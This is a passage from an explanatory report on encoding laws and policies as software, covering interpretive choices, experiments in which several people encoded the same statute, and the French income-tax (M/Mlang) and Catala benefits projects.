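- *Orientation* is the influence of the encoding's purpose, its users and the views of the people who wrote it.

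One encoding of the ePayments Code, a voluntary Australian code of conduct for electronic payments, worked well for its original purpose of informing consumers but would have needed changes for any other use. A company that used it to check its payment software could miss duties that matter little to consumers. The choice of atoms, the basic terms of an encoding, can also distort a rule. When two encoders worked separately on Australia's copyright exception for "research or study", one wrote a single atom and the other wrote several. Only the version with several atoms fits how a court had handled the phrase.

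The map comparison helps encoders notice their choices but not decide between them. Legal translators have argued for over a century about how to make such choices. In 1907 Virgile Rossel translated the Swiss Civil Code from German into natural French, departing from the exact wording, and was heavily criticized for it. Three of the positions in that debate also apply to code.

An encoder can be faithful to the *text*, adding nothing to it and passing any ambiguity on to the user. An encoder can be faithful to the *legal instrument*, using its purpose, background documents and binding court decisions to work out its intended effect. Or an encoder can be faithful to the *function* of the code, using any material that serves the client's purpose.

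The Australian case *Smoker v Pharmacy Restructuring Authority* shows how these positions differ. By statute, the authority "must comply with the relevant guidelines", but "must" suggests a duty and "guidelines" suggests advice. An encoder faithful to the text would keep both words in the name of the atom and leave the user to work out whether the guidelines are binding. The court traced the wording to an earlier agreement between the minister and the pharmacists' guild. An encoder free to use any helpful material would have been the most likely to find that agreement.

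Only an encoding written to be faithful to the instrument is meant to give directly the result a court would give. An encoder working for a bank might make the rules stricter than the law so that doubtful transactions trigger a warning. This is sensible for the bank, but an outsider who re-ran the code and got "breach" could be looking at lawful conduct. The outsider needs to know what the encoding was for to interpret the result.

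### How code can freeze one reading

Laurence Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, written for COHUBICOL, that encoding a rule loses something even when the encoder chooses the best available reading. People interpret a written rule when they apply it to a particular case, and anyone affected can argue for a different meaning. An encoder has to choose the meaning beforehand, for every future case, and the program then applies it immediately. Lawyers describe statutes as "always speaking" because courts can adapt them to new circumstances. Diver worries that outdated code is "never listening", meaning that it keeps applying the old interpretation after circumstances change.

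Diver also objects that this gives too much power to whoever writes the code. In a constitutional system, courts have the final word on what a statute means. If a court rejects an encoder's reading, someone has to interpret the judgment to turn it into code, probably someone in the government whose rule the court was reviewing. Diver concludes that rules as code should never have legal effect.

A misreading of a statute is harder to challenge once it is built into software. A report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, found that the software for the welfare benefit Universal Credit departed from the legislation in places and left officials no room to work around the errors, for example by accepting some claims early when fairness required it.

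How serious the problem is depends on how the software's verdict is used. Diver accepts that some uses, such as helping drafters check a bill, can strengthen legal protection. The argument is strongest against run-time checks, which block an action before anyone can dispute the reading. If an AI agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer needs to be able to complain to a person with the authority to overrule the code.

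### Discretion as an input

The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) of Jersey's legislative drafting office rejects the common view that rules as code suits only precise rules. It treats a discretionary decision as "just another input point". For example, if a jury accepts that a defendant's force was reasonable, it acquits, and otherwise it convicts. The software guides a human decision-maker to the right question and then, depending on the answer, to the next one, but leaves the judgment to that person. CRLP handles undefined ordinary words the same way, because someone has to decide whether the facts fit them.

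Software can still partly check a policy that requires human judgment. Suppose an official has to judge whether a pupil is disabled under the council's transport policy. Under either grouping of the words, that judgment affects the result only for pupils aged 12 or over who live in the district. Software can decide all the other cases from a date of birth and an address, and an outsider can re-run them. For pupils whose result depends on the official's judgment, the outsider can confirm that the official answered the right question and that the result follows from the answer, but not that the answer was right.

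Encoding a policy does less to make compliance verifiable as more of the policy depends on judgement. If a company's only instruction to its AI agent is to act reasonably, the encoding has a single condition, "the agent acted reasonably", and the verdict is whatever someone enters for it. Re-running the encoding shows only that the verdict matches that entry.

An AI agent may also act too often for a person to answer each question, so a company will be tempted to have a language model answer instead. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) warns that different interpretations of the same rule can make a model's behaviour inconsistent. Legal systems limit this problem with safeguards such as published appeal decisions, but the usual methods of training AI systems to follow rules lack comparable safeguards. Having a model fill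 in the atom therefore brings the ambiguity back at the point where the encoding was supposed to contain it.

CRLP's modest approach also limits its encodings to what is on the face of the legislation, without case law or unwritten general principles. A statute may create an offence without mentioning that young children cannot commit it or that duress can be a defence. Under an encoding of that statute, a six-year-old could meet all the conditions of the offence. Matthew Waddington, who leads the project, distinguishes what an act says from what it means for someone's rights, and CRLP encodes only the first.

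CRLP expects others to build on this base. In its example of the rules for vetting bank customers, the drafting office would publish the if-then structure, the government department would add its view of the meaning, the regulator would add its guidance, and each bank would add its own procedures. Each addition would let the software decide more cases by itself, but would also introduce assumptions that a court might reject. The base version is therefore the safest from legal challenge, but it can verify the least.

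### Repairing the text

Supporters of encoding also argue that it exposes ambiguity, which drafters can then remove. Allen made this point in 1957, as did Sergot and colleagues in 1986. CRLP encodes bills during drafting for this reason. In the transport example, the council could rewrite its offer as "pupils who live in the district and are either under 12 or disabled". Both encoders would then write the same rule, and the solver's proofs would apply to the policy as well as to the code.

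However, an encoder has to notice an ambiguity before anyone can repair it. A phrase such as "reasonable excuse" is easy to notice, but a programmer who copies the words in order may never see that a missing pair of brackets allows a second reading.

Ma and Wilson point out that uncertainty about sentence structure is often accidental, while uncertainty about what words mean is often deliberate. Legislators sometimes agree on a vague phrase because they cannot agree on a precise one. An encoder who makes that phrase precise settles a question that the legislature chose to leave open.

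Unclear wording is easier to fix in a company's policy than in a statute. A company that wrote the instructions for its own AI agent can change an unclear sentence the same afternoon, and it has the authority to decide what the sentence should mean, while someone encoding an existing law does not.

### Encoding more than one reading

Jason Morris (2020), in a University of Alberta thesis, argues that most criticisms of automated legal reasoning lose their force if one treats an encoding as one interpretation of the law rather than the correct one. This description is more accurate and makes a compliance finding easier to dispute, but it also weakens the finding, because "the agent complied with the policy" becomes "the agent complied with the policy as this encoder reads it".

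A checker can still settle some cases by running several readings of an ambiguous rule. In the transport example, the two rules agree on six of the eight combinations, so the verdict on those six is the same whichever grouping is right, as long as the atoms are correct. Only pupils under 12 from outside the district need a person to decide what the policy means. A computer could run even 48 readings in almost no time, although someone would first have to write them all down. This method doesn't work for vague terms, because nobody can list every possible meaning of "good character".

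## Studies of people encoding the same rules

A checker can apply several readings of a rule only after someone has found them. One way to find them is to have several people encode the same text independently and compare their code. Researchers have done this with Australian copyright law, American speed limits and American bankruptcy law.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, Witt and colleagues asked three research assistants with legal training to encode sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. The three had already worked together on a larger encoding project with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They wrote in Turnip, a coding language for defeasible deontic logic, and had up to seven and a half hours for each of two weekly tasks.

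In the first week they encoded sections 40, 41, 41A and 42, which allow people to use copyright works fairly, without permission, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They worked in separate files and could not communicate with each other. The researchers told them to assume that copyright existed in the works and to encode only the sections, without case law.

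The three began the second week with a compulsory two-hour online meeting, where they drafted a shared list of atoms. Each then worked alone on sections 31, 32 and 36, which set out what rights copyright gives, which works qualify and what counts as infringement. They could consult the list but not edit it.

A program then scored how alike the encodings were. For each pair of coders, it divided the number of atoms they had in common by the average number of atoms the two had written, and it did the same for rules. The researchers also cleaned the code by hand and ran the program again. They made the capitalisation uniform, removed words such as "the" and "a", put verbs in the present tense and repaired rules that Turnip could not run. These are the averages for the three pairs:

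| | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The 4% figure overstates how much the coders disagreed. Although everyone had read the same four sections, one pair had no atoms in common that week and another had about one. But cleaning the code raised the average to almost 40% without anyone changing their view of the law, so much of the apparent disagreement was about how to write names.

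The meeting probably helped, since the cleaned scores rose too, but it's hard to tell how much. The coders had another week of practice by then, and nobody encoded the second week's sections without attending the meeting. Witt and colleagues switched sections so that familiarity with the text could not explain the gain, but this also prevents a direct comparison between the weeks. The coders had also just agreed on a list of names, so the atom score was almost bound to rise. The rule score, which is more informative because the meeting dealt with terms, stayed below 40% even after cleaning.

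Some of the remaining difference came from how finely each coder divided the text. In the first week, one coder wrote 106 atoms for the four sections, while the others wrote 60 and 47. In the "research or study" example above, also from that week, one coder's single atom corresponded to at least eight of another's. Witt and colleagues reconciled the two versions with one extra rule, making the single atom true whenever any of the eight is true. They recommend starting with small atoms and grouping them later, because an encoder who starts with large ones has to go back to the statute to split them.

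### One provision encoded in two ways

Section 31(1)(c) gives the owner of copyright in a literary, musical or dramatic work, other than a computer program, the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it commercially. One coder wrote a single rule, which in simplified form is:

- literary, dramatic or musical work, and copyright exists, and not a computer program ⇒ exclusive rental right

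Another coder wrote a general rule, an exception and a priority:

- a: work of a kind this section covers, and copyright exists ⇒ exclusive rental right
- b: computer program ⇒ no exclusive rental right
- b > a

The scoring program compares strings of text, so it finds no match between these rules, even though they give the same result for most works. If the facts are complete, the owner of a recorded song gets the right under both versions, and the owner of a computer program gets it under neither. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and think the single rule is more straightforward.

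The two versions can still give different results when a fact is missing. Suppose a record lists a work as a song but has no entry for whether it is a computer program. The single rule gives the owner no rental right, because nobody has established that the song isn't a program. The other version grants the right, because its exception applies only if someone has established that the song is a program. Neither a string comparison nor a test with every fact filled in can detect this difference.

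A difference that matters to a lawyer may also barely change the score. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when someone decides whether a use for research or study is fair. Australian courts treat "shall" as creating a duty. Two coders therefore wrote the matters as obligations, but the third wrote them as plain statements. Under the plain version, an official who ignored one of the matters would breach no duty. In the rules the paper prints for this subsection, only one coder included how much of the work was copied, though the others may have dealt with it elsewhere.

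Witt and colleagues did not run the three encodings on a common set of cases, so their scores do not show how often the encodings would disagree about whether someone had infringed copyright. Three programs with a rule similarity of 39% could always reach the same verdict or often reach different ones. The researchers tried the code on a few decided court cases but left thorough testing for later work. They acknowledge that they cannot say for certain how well the encodings match the statute.

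### Fifty-two programs for one commute

An earlier experiment did compare verdicts. Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Greg Conti of West Point, the US military academy, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, presented it at Stanford in April 2013, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports. It later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, under the title *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

The researchers chose speed limits because they look like the easiest law to encode. Speeding is typically a strict liability offence, so nobody has to prove what the driver knew or intended. A car recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each independently wrote a program to find the violations and issue mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical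 Ethics blog.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point with two weeks to finish, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They all received the same speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and the same file of speed limits. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third group received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and a spoken briefing on it.

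An example shows how the counts could differ so much. Suppose a car reports its speed once a second on a road with a 50 mph limit. The driver does 54 for a minute, slows to 50 for one second, then does 53 for another minute. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit issues 120 tickets. One that counts each unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence issues two, and one that allows up to 5 mph over the limit, as many police officers do, issues none.

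Since everyone had the same data, the spread came from how they counted offences in a continuous record of speeding, not from fact extraction. This question had rarely mattered, because an officer with a speed gun usually takes one measurement and writes one ticket. The logs of an AI agent raise the same problem. If an agent's policy forbids it to reveal customers' addresses and it repeats one address in six messages, someone has to decide whether that is one breach or six.

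The range overstates how much people disagree when they are trying to do the same thing. Part of the difference came from the instructions, as Robohub also notes, because the researchers asked one group to encode the letter of the law and another to encode its intent. A single unusual program can also set either end of a range. Students in the letter group themselves noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a real officer would.

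The researchers recommend a written specification and rigorous testing, because reasonable programmers read the law so differently. But a specification is itself an interpretation of the law. If its writers decide that a minute of speeding is one offence, programmers who follow it will agree with each other even if a court would not. The experiment could measure only how consistent the programs were with each other, because there was no official number of tickets to show whether they applied the law correctly.

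### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, chose a text where part of the right answer is undisputed. They recruited 25 people through the mailing lists of a large American public university and formed 15 teams. The 19 computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience, and the six legal experts were second- or third-year law students with professional legal experience. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs and six each worked with a law student.

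Each team had to build a web tool that asks people about their debts and tells them whether part of section 523 of the US Bankruptcy Code applies to them. That section lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support or alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loan would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a person who owes child support may still be able to get rid of a student loan. The teams could search the internet. They had up to five hours and took about three on average, including a warm-up exercise.

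The researchers then tested every tool with invented debtors who had different combinations of debts. Only two of the 15 tools gave complete and correct advice about all three types. One came from the nine teams of computer scientists and the other from the six mixed teams.

Many of the computer scientists had misread the statute. Several teams believed a person could escape debts from fraud by going to college. One pair noticed that this didn't seem right but kept it because the text appeared to mean that. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user reported having paid it, so a user who also had a student loan never learned that it might be forgiven. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students.

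The law students generally understood the statute, but the code often did not reflect their understanding. Five of the six mixed teams relied on a written outline, flowchart or similar plan that the law student drew up for the programmer. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud. Several plans did not mention people with more than one type of debt, so the programmer had to guess. Programmers also treated the plan as final, and some kept following it after the law student asked aloud for something different.

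Both successful teams had argued about the law or explained it at length. One team was a pair of computer scientists, one of whom thought that the parts of the section depended on each other. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation from a consumer law charity and persuaded the first otherwise. In the mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the program's files worked and eventually wrote the design in a form close to code. These discussions could plausibly explain the teams' success, but two teams are too few to establish that.

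The study's setup may have contributed to the errors. The instructions asked for a program that predicts whether the section applies to a user's case, and the starter files provided one page for the result. A team could easily take this to mean one verdict per person, although the statute requires one per debt. The researchers also counted incomplete advice as incorrect, so the thirteen failures include tools that were right about one debt but ignored the others, a less serious mistake than telling fraudsters to enrol in college.

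### How teams handled "undue hardship"

The student loan exception tested how teams would encode a vague phrase. Most US federal appeals courts interpret it using the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying the loan, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two others use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

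None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six built tools that asked the user whether repayment would cause undue hardship. Two copied a definition from disability law, where the term refers to the burden on employers. One left out the exception, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy.

Asking the user is not necessarily a mistake, since CRLP would also treat a judgement like this as an input. But the users here were debtors without lawyers, and most of the tools did not help them work out what the words meant.

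All six mixed teams noticed that "minimal standard of living" was ambiguous. One told users to see a lawyer, and the other five each replaced the phrase with a more concrete test that was stricter than the courts'. Several law students used the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people who live above it. One team asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors some small comforts, such as a pet.

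The law students made these changes because they believed a computer needs sharp categories. A sharp category does not have to be strict, since a team could have set its income limit well above the poverty line. Escher and colleagues suggest that future research should investigate whether encoding vague terms generally makes rules stricter. Five teams working on one phrase cannot settle this. If the pattern is general, encoding errors will consistently hurt the people who most need the exception, rather than cancel out over many cases.

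### Whether the teams noticed their errors

Every team tested its tool before submitting it, but participants did not recognise the errors in their finished tools. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in the testing. In another mixed team, the tool produced an error that did not recur when the programmer tried again with slightly different inputs. The programmer declared that the tool worked, and the law student agreed to submit it unchanged.

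Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants which uses of their tools they would accept. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would have put them on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks record the tools' output as the official result of a case, but none of the law students would.

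The law students were cautious because they thought the tools were too simple for real cases and had too little legal research behind them, not because they had found the faults. These were sound reasons to keep the tools out of court, but they would not have led anyone to repair the child support question. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused to let the courts use their tools, and one of the two belonged to the mixed team that got the structure right.

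### What the samples can show

Burdon and colleagues present a case report on encoding Australia's financial product design law, which requires issuers to define which customers each product suits and to take reasonable steps to sell it accordingly. Encoders have to decide how to handle "reasonable steps", much as the teams in the bankruptcy study did with "undue hardship". A case report can describe such choices in more depth than a similarity score can, but measuring how often encoders would choose differently requires independent encodings of the same law.

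The experiments give better evidence that encoders diverge than of how often they do. Two of the 15 teams succeeded, so the true success rate for teams like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The difference between one success in nine teams and one in six is also far too small to show whether adding a law student helps.

Witt and colleagues' coders had worked on the same project with the same coding conventions, so coders without that shared background would probably have differed more. The bankruptcy teams and the West Point students were mostly new to encoding law, and experienced people would probably have done better. Escher and colleagues think their setup resembles the work of nonprofits and legal hackathons, and warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. None of these experiments tested a group of experienced lawyers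 and programmers with months to work on a single text.

The remedies also had different aims. The meeting about atoms was meant to make the code more alike, and it probably did, but nobody checked whether the verdicts became more alike. The specification for speeding tickets was meant to settle the requirements before anyone wrote code. Adding a law student helped the team understand the statute better but did not visibly improve the tool. Witt and colleagues also recommend that coders work in pairs and that projects share standard banks of legal atoms, but they tested neither.

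A simpler remedy would be for a lawyer to write test cases before coding starts. In the bankruptcy study, a test case with one debtor who owed money for fraud, child support and a student loan would have exposed every tool that stopped after the first debt. A lawyer who knows that people can have several debts at once could write this test without reading any code.

Another remedy is to have two teams encode a policy separately and then investigate every case where their programs give different results. If the programs use the same atoms, a solver can find these cases automatically. This would have exposed the problems with the speeding programs, which gave different results for almost everything. It would have been less reliable for the bankruptcy tools, because several teams independently made the same mistake. Comparing the tools of two teams that misread the fraud provision would not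 have revealed the error, since both tools would have wrongly let a fraudster escape a debt by going to college.

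## The French tax and benefits encodings

The French tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), has run an encoding of the whole income tax since 1990 and updates it every year. France's tax code is about 3,500 pages long. Taxpayers check an online form that the state has usually filled in, and the DGFiP's program calculates what they owe. The result is legally binding, so mistakes in the encoding directly affect people's tax bills.

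### The M language

The authority's rules are in M, a programming language designed for this one task. An M program is a long list of formulas and error checks. The *compiler*, the software that turns M into something a computer can run, sorts them into a workable order. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, counted 92,000 lines of M in the 2018 version, spread over 48 files. One of their simplified examples gives a better tax break to families with three or more children:

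*if children + 0 > 2, tax break = the minimum break or 20% of the tax owed, whichever is larger; otherwise, tax break = the minimum break*

The "+ 0" turns a blank box into a zero. Without it, M would treat the blank as a missing value, and comparing a missing value with 2 gives another missing value. A person without children who left the box blank would then get no tax break instead of the minimum one.

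M also had no way to define a calculation once and run it repeatedly. In the 1990s, the authority began running the whole calculation twice with slightly different parameters to show taxpayers how a reform affected them. The authority lacked the expertise to extend M, so in 1995 its staff started writing the extra logic in C, a general-purpose language. The C code grew to 35,000 lines as staff added special cases, and it exchanged data with the M rules through shared variables. Any change in the law could then require edits in both languages.

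Lawyers could not easily check the result. One article of law can correspond to several M rules in different parts of the program (Merigoux 2022, *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*). The people who test the software for the authority discuss test cases, not the code, with the programmers.

After many freedom of information requests, the French tax authority published most of its M rules. It kept secret the C layer, which decided when and how to apply those rules, because it feared that someone could exploit security flaws in it. Outsiders could therefore read tens of thousands of lines of official rules but could not recompute a tax bill.

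### Rebuilding the compiler

Merigoux and his colleagues set out to replace the old compiler and the C layer while keeping the M rules. Their compiler, Mlang, had to treat every formula exactly as the old compiler did, but the tax authority had not published the old compiler.

They took over a year to work out how M behaved. They began by typing invented households into the authority's simplified online simulator and adjusting their model of M until the answers matched. This persuaded the authority to take them seriously and let them read the compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took no information away. Only then could they understand the C layer and some odd rounding rules. M rounds by adding 0.50005 where ordinary rounding adds 0.5, so €10.49996 becomes €11. Someone who encoded the tax from the legal text alone would have no reason to do this, and their result could occasionally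 differ from the official one by a euro.

The team then wrote a precise definition of M in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and proved that every well-formed M program ends in a value or a declared error. To replace the C layer, they designed M++, a small language for running the M rules several times with different inputs.

To validate Mlang, they used a private set of tests that the authority's lawyers write by hand each year. Mlang matched the expected result in all 476 usable cases. Bae notes that Mlang later passed the tests for 2018 to 2021 as well. Even a perfect score on 476 randomly chosen French households would be compatible with errors in about one household in 160, and these cases were not randomly chosen. They cover a limited variety of households, and the authority did not share its tests for tax bills that it adjusts after an audit.

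The researchers therefore generated more tests. They randomly changed the lawyers' cases to make 1,267 new ones, which Mlang also passed, but these were so similar to the originals that they exercised little new code. They also used a fuzzer, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of a program. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which the team reduced to 275 that covered the same code. These households tested calculations that the lawyers' tests had missed and exposed a few bugs, all in Mlang.

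These results show that Mlang handles the M rules much as the old compiler did. They are weaker evidence of whether the rules match the tax code, because both compilers run the same rules and would reproduce any legal mistake in them. The lawyers' tests do check the rules against the law, but only as the authority reads it and only for the situations its lawyers thought of.

### Asking a solver about the income tax

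In principle, a solver could go further than these tests and determine, for example, whether any French family loses more than a euro when it earns an extra euro.

An early prototype from the French research used a solver to analyse the tax program. For the full program, Merigoux and colleagues tried KLEE, a tool that explores a program's possible paths with a solver's help, but it had very little support for the approximate decimal numbers that M uses. Their paper therefore reports no solver result about the income tax as a whole. This obstacle can probably be removed, because the tests still gave the correct results when they replaced the approximate decimals with whole numbers large enough to hold the same values. They planned to try solver-based tools again on that version, and to use the fuzzer to look for households with extremely high marginal tax rates, which might raise legal questions.

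Solvers have achieved more on a newer French encoding, the housing benefits program in Catala, a language for tax and benefits law. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that runs a program on one household, records which conditions were true, and uses a solver to find a household that would change the result of one of them. Suppose a tax has a rate of 20%, an exemption for incomes up to $10,000, and a 15% rate for families with three or more children. Starting with a childless person on $50,000, the tool would look for someone on a low income, then a large family, and then a large family on a low income. The last case meets both exceptions, and the program has no answer for it if the encoder has not ranked them.

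The tool generated 186,390 test cases for the housing benefits program, which was 19,655 lines long by then. It can automatically flag cases where no rule applies or two rules conflict. In the others, the program returns an amount that only someone who knows the law can check, and there are too many to check by hand.

### How Catala works

Mlang left the legal content of the income tax unchanged, whereas Catala was an attempt to change how people write such programs. For *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) interviewed lawyers and programmers in a large French administration. Officially, the lawyers wrote a detailed specification in ordinary language and the programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the statute. In practice, the specification was often ambiguous, and the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases,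 but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

The French army's pay system is an example of how badly encoding rules in software can go. Military pay depends on 174 bonuses and supplements. The state tried three times to modernise the software, using contractors who had little connection to the military statutes, and then had to scrap the system. Some families received a paycheck of three cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums.

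In a Catala program, each paragraph of law stands above the code that implements it, and a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. As in the statute, a general rule comes first and later paragraphs override it. Each value has a base case and can have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The program uses an exception if one applies and the base case otherwise. If two unranked exceptions apply, the program stops with an error, whereas the defeasible logic described earlier would reach no conclusion. Catala's method is a form of default logic, which is related to defeasible logic.

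Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate the language on section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts profit from selling one's home. A lawyer who worked with them considers it one of the hardest sections in the code. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and used it as a main residence for at least two years in total during the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000. In simplified form, the Catala version is:

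- ownership requirement met: if periods of ownership in the last five years total at least 730 days
- use requirement met: if periods of residence in the last five years total at least 730 days
- uncapped exemption: the whole profit if both requirements are met, otherwise $0
- cap: $250,000
- exemption: the uncapped exemption or the cap, whichever is smaller

Suppose Ana makes a $400,000 profit selling a house she has owned and lived in for three years. She meets both requirements, so her exemption before the cap is $400,000. The cap reduces it to $250,000, and she pays tax on the other $150,000.

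Even these few lines contain decisions about the law. Paragraph (a) does not define a year, so the team took the 365-day figure from a tax regulation. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether the two years of ownership and the two years of residence must be the same years. The team recorded the two sets of periods separately, which allows them to be different. A tenant who rents a house for two years, buys it, moves out at once and sells it two years later therefore gets the exemption, although she never lived in the house while she owned it.

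Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples who file a joint tax return. Either spouse may be the owner, but both must have lived there for long enough, and neither may have used the exemption for another sale in the past two years. In Catala, this is one more definition:

- exception, if the conditions of (A) are met: cap = $500,000

If Ana is married to Ben, who has lived in the house with her for three years, the exception replaces the base case and the couple's whole $400,000 is exempt. If the encoder leaves out the word "exception", the program has two definitions of the cap with equal rank. Catala still accepts the program, which works for unmarried people and fails only for couples like Ana and Ben. CUTECat's method can find this sort of fault in advance.

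Suppose Ben moved in only a year ago. The couple then doesn't meet the conditions of paragraph (A), so paragraph (B) gives them the sum of the caps that each would have if they were unmarried. Ana's is $250,000 and Ben's is zero, so their cap is back to $250,000. To calculate this, the program has to apply the single-person rules to each of them. Paragraph (4) is harder to encode because the program has to apply (A) as of an earlier date. A widow who sells within two years of her husband's death keeps the $500,000 cap if the couple met the conditions of (A) just before he died.

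### What the F* proof covers

The Catala compiler translates programs into ordinary programming languages, and a mistake in how it translates exceptions would affect every law written in Catala. The team therefore used F*, another proof-checking system, to prove that this step preserves the meaning of the program. The proof is about 3,500 lines long. Before finishing it, the team discovered that the standard version of the theorem was false for their translation, and they had to find a weaker one that holds.

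The proof does not cover every feature of the language, and the real compiler does not run the code that F* checked. Instead, the team compared about 100 lines of the compiler with about 100 lines of the F* code by eye. These gaps are small in a program of 13,000 lines, and the proof still gives better assurance than most government software has. But it concerns only the compiler and does not show that the team read section 121 correctly.

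OCaml's catalogue page for the language, *Catala*, describes programs written this way as "faithful-by-construction". This is too strong, because putting the law beside the code makes a misreading easier to see, but someone still has to check for one.

The team tested whether lawyers can check the code against the law by recruiting 15 law graduates at a Paris university. After a short briefing on section 121, the students had ten minutes with the text and code for paragraph (a), then answered questions. They mostly found the code readable and could connect it to the law, but were more divided on whether they could certify that it does exactly what the law says and nothing more. The researchers attribute this to the students' unfamiliarity with American tax law and acknowledge that the study was not rigorous. Still, a compliance check would need a lawyer to certify the code, and this was the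 question on which the group was least sure.

### The family benefits bug

The team's largest test in 2021 was France's family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children, the family's income and where it lives. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code plus various executive orders. The Catala version, including the text of the law, is about 1,500 lines long.

The team first ran test cases through its program and the state's official online simulator, and found no differences. They could not compare results for a child in the care of social services because the simulator did not cover that situation. The simulator's source code was public as part of OpenFisca, a free model of the French tax and benefits system written in Python. The researchers read the 365 lines on family benefits and found that OpenFisca had left out the rule in article L755-12 that exempts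 families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income limit for family benefits. A well-off family with one child in Martinique could therefore have seen a lower figure than the law gave it. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code after the researchers reported the error.

Comparing outputs had missed the bug, presumably because no test case involved a well-off, one-child family overseas. The researchers found it because they had worked through the law article by article and knew what to look for in someone else's code. This is the clearest French example of a check against the law finding an error that tests had missed.

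The body of the Catala paper places the bug in OpenFisca, whose results are not legally binding. The paper contains no evidence that the Caisse d'Allocations Familiales, the agency that pays the benefits, paid any family the wrong amount. The agency's own system was written in a different language, COBOL, and had 6.9 million lines in 2022. Some accounts make the bug sound more serious than it was. *Closing the Loop* places it in the agency's production software, and the Catala paper's summary refers to the "official implementation".

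### Errors in the law itself

The team's next project, the French housing benefits, was much larger. Merigoux reports that the researchers collected 106 pages of legal text and wrote about 7,000 lines of code. In the process, they found that an executive order gave one amount as €459 when it should have been €59.47, and that another table of figures was missing. The government corrected both in an order of 29 July 2022.

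An encoder who copied the order exactly would have entered €459, which is wrong by any sensible reading, as a court would probably agree. Tests might have caught the error, but only if their author had taken the correct amount from another source.

The work also revealed many small decisions that the texts leave to whoever writes the software. Bae notes that the team identified these "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing programs' outputs. Comparison would have missed any choice the programs shared, as with the bankruptcy tools, so someone has to ask why the code does what it does and which article requires it.

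### The position in 2026

By 2020, the tax authority had formally approved Mlang as a replacement, and Merigoux and colleagues expected it to process every French tax return within a few years. Public evidence since then shows that the authority has taken over the project, but not exactly when it did so or whether it has retired the old compiler. The researchers' repository, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, became read-only on 30 January 2026. Around the same time, a Mlang repository appeared under the tax authority's name on a public-sector code site, according to code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*, a page in the French government's software catalogue. The page describes it as the compiler for the M language, "used to compute the income tax of French taxpayers", which could refer to the compiler or only to the language.

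In either case, the income tax rules are still written in M, and the authority regularly publishes them. Mlang gives outsiders a free compiler for these rules, which they lacked before 2020. The researchers published no case in which Mlang and the old software gave different tax bills, but they could compare the two only on the tests they had. The archived repository includes a warning that the code Mlang produces is not legally guaranteed to be correct.

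Catala is still under development. Its main repository received new code on 25 April 2026, according to code.gouv.fr, and COHUBICOL lists use in production among its developers' aims. In 2022, three units of the tax authority had separate income tax programs in three programming languages, and Merigoux proposed that a single Catala source could generate the code for tax bills, online simulators and economic forecasts. But researchers wrote the published family and housing benefits programs, which do not replace the benefits agency's software. If a family runs one of these programs and gets a higher figure than the agency paid, it can ask the agency about a specific line of code and the article of law beside it, but the agency's figure stands until the agency or a court changes it.

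## Government trials and failures outside France

France encoded a whole tax and has kept the program running for decades. Many of the best-known projects elsewhere were trials that lasted weeks or months, and the teams that ran them usually wrote the main public account of them. Outsiders have examined the failures much more closely. Courts and a royal commission investigated Robodebt, an Australian system that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people.

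### New Zealand's Better Rules

New Zealand's 2018 Better Rules report describes a three-week project by a core group of nine people, assembled by the Service Innovation Lab. Five came from the tax department, two from the business ministry and one from the office that drafts legislation. The ninth was a software developer on loan from a private company.

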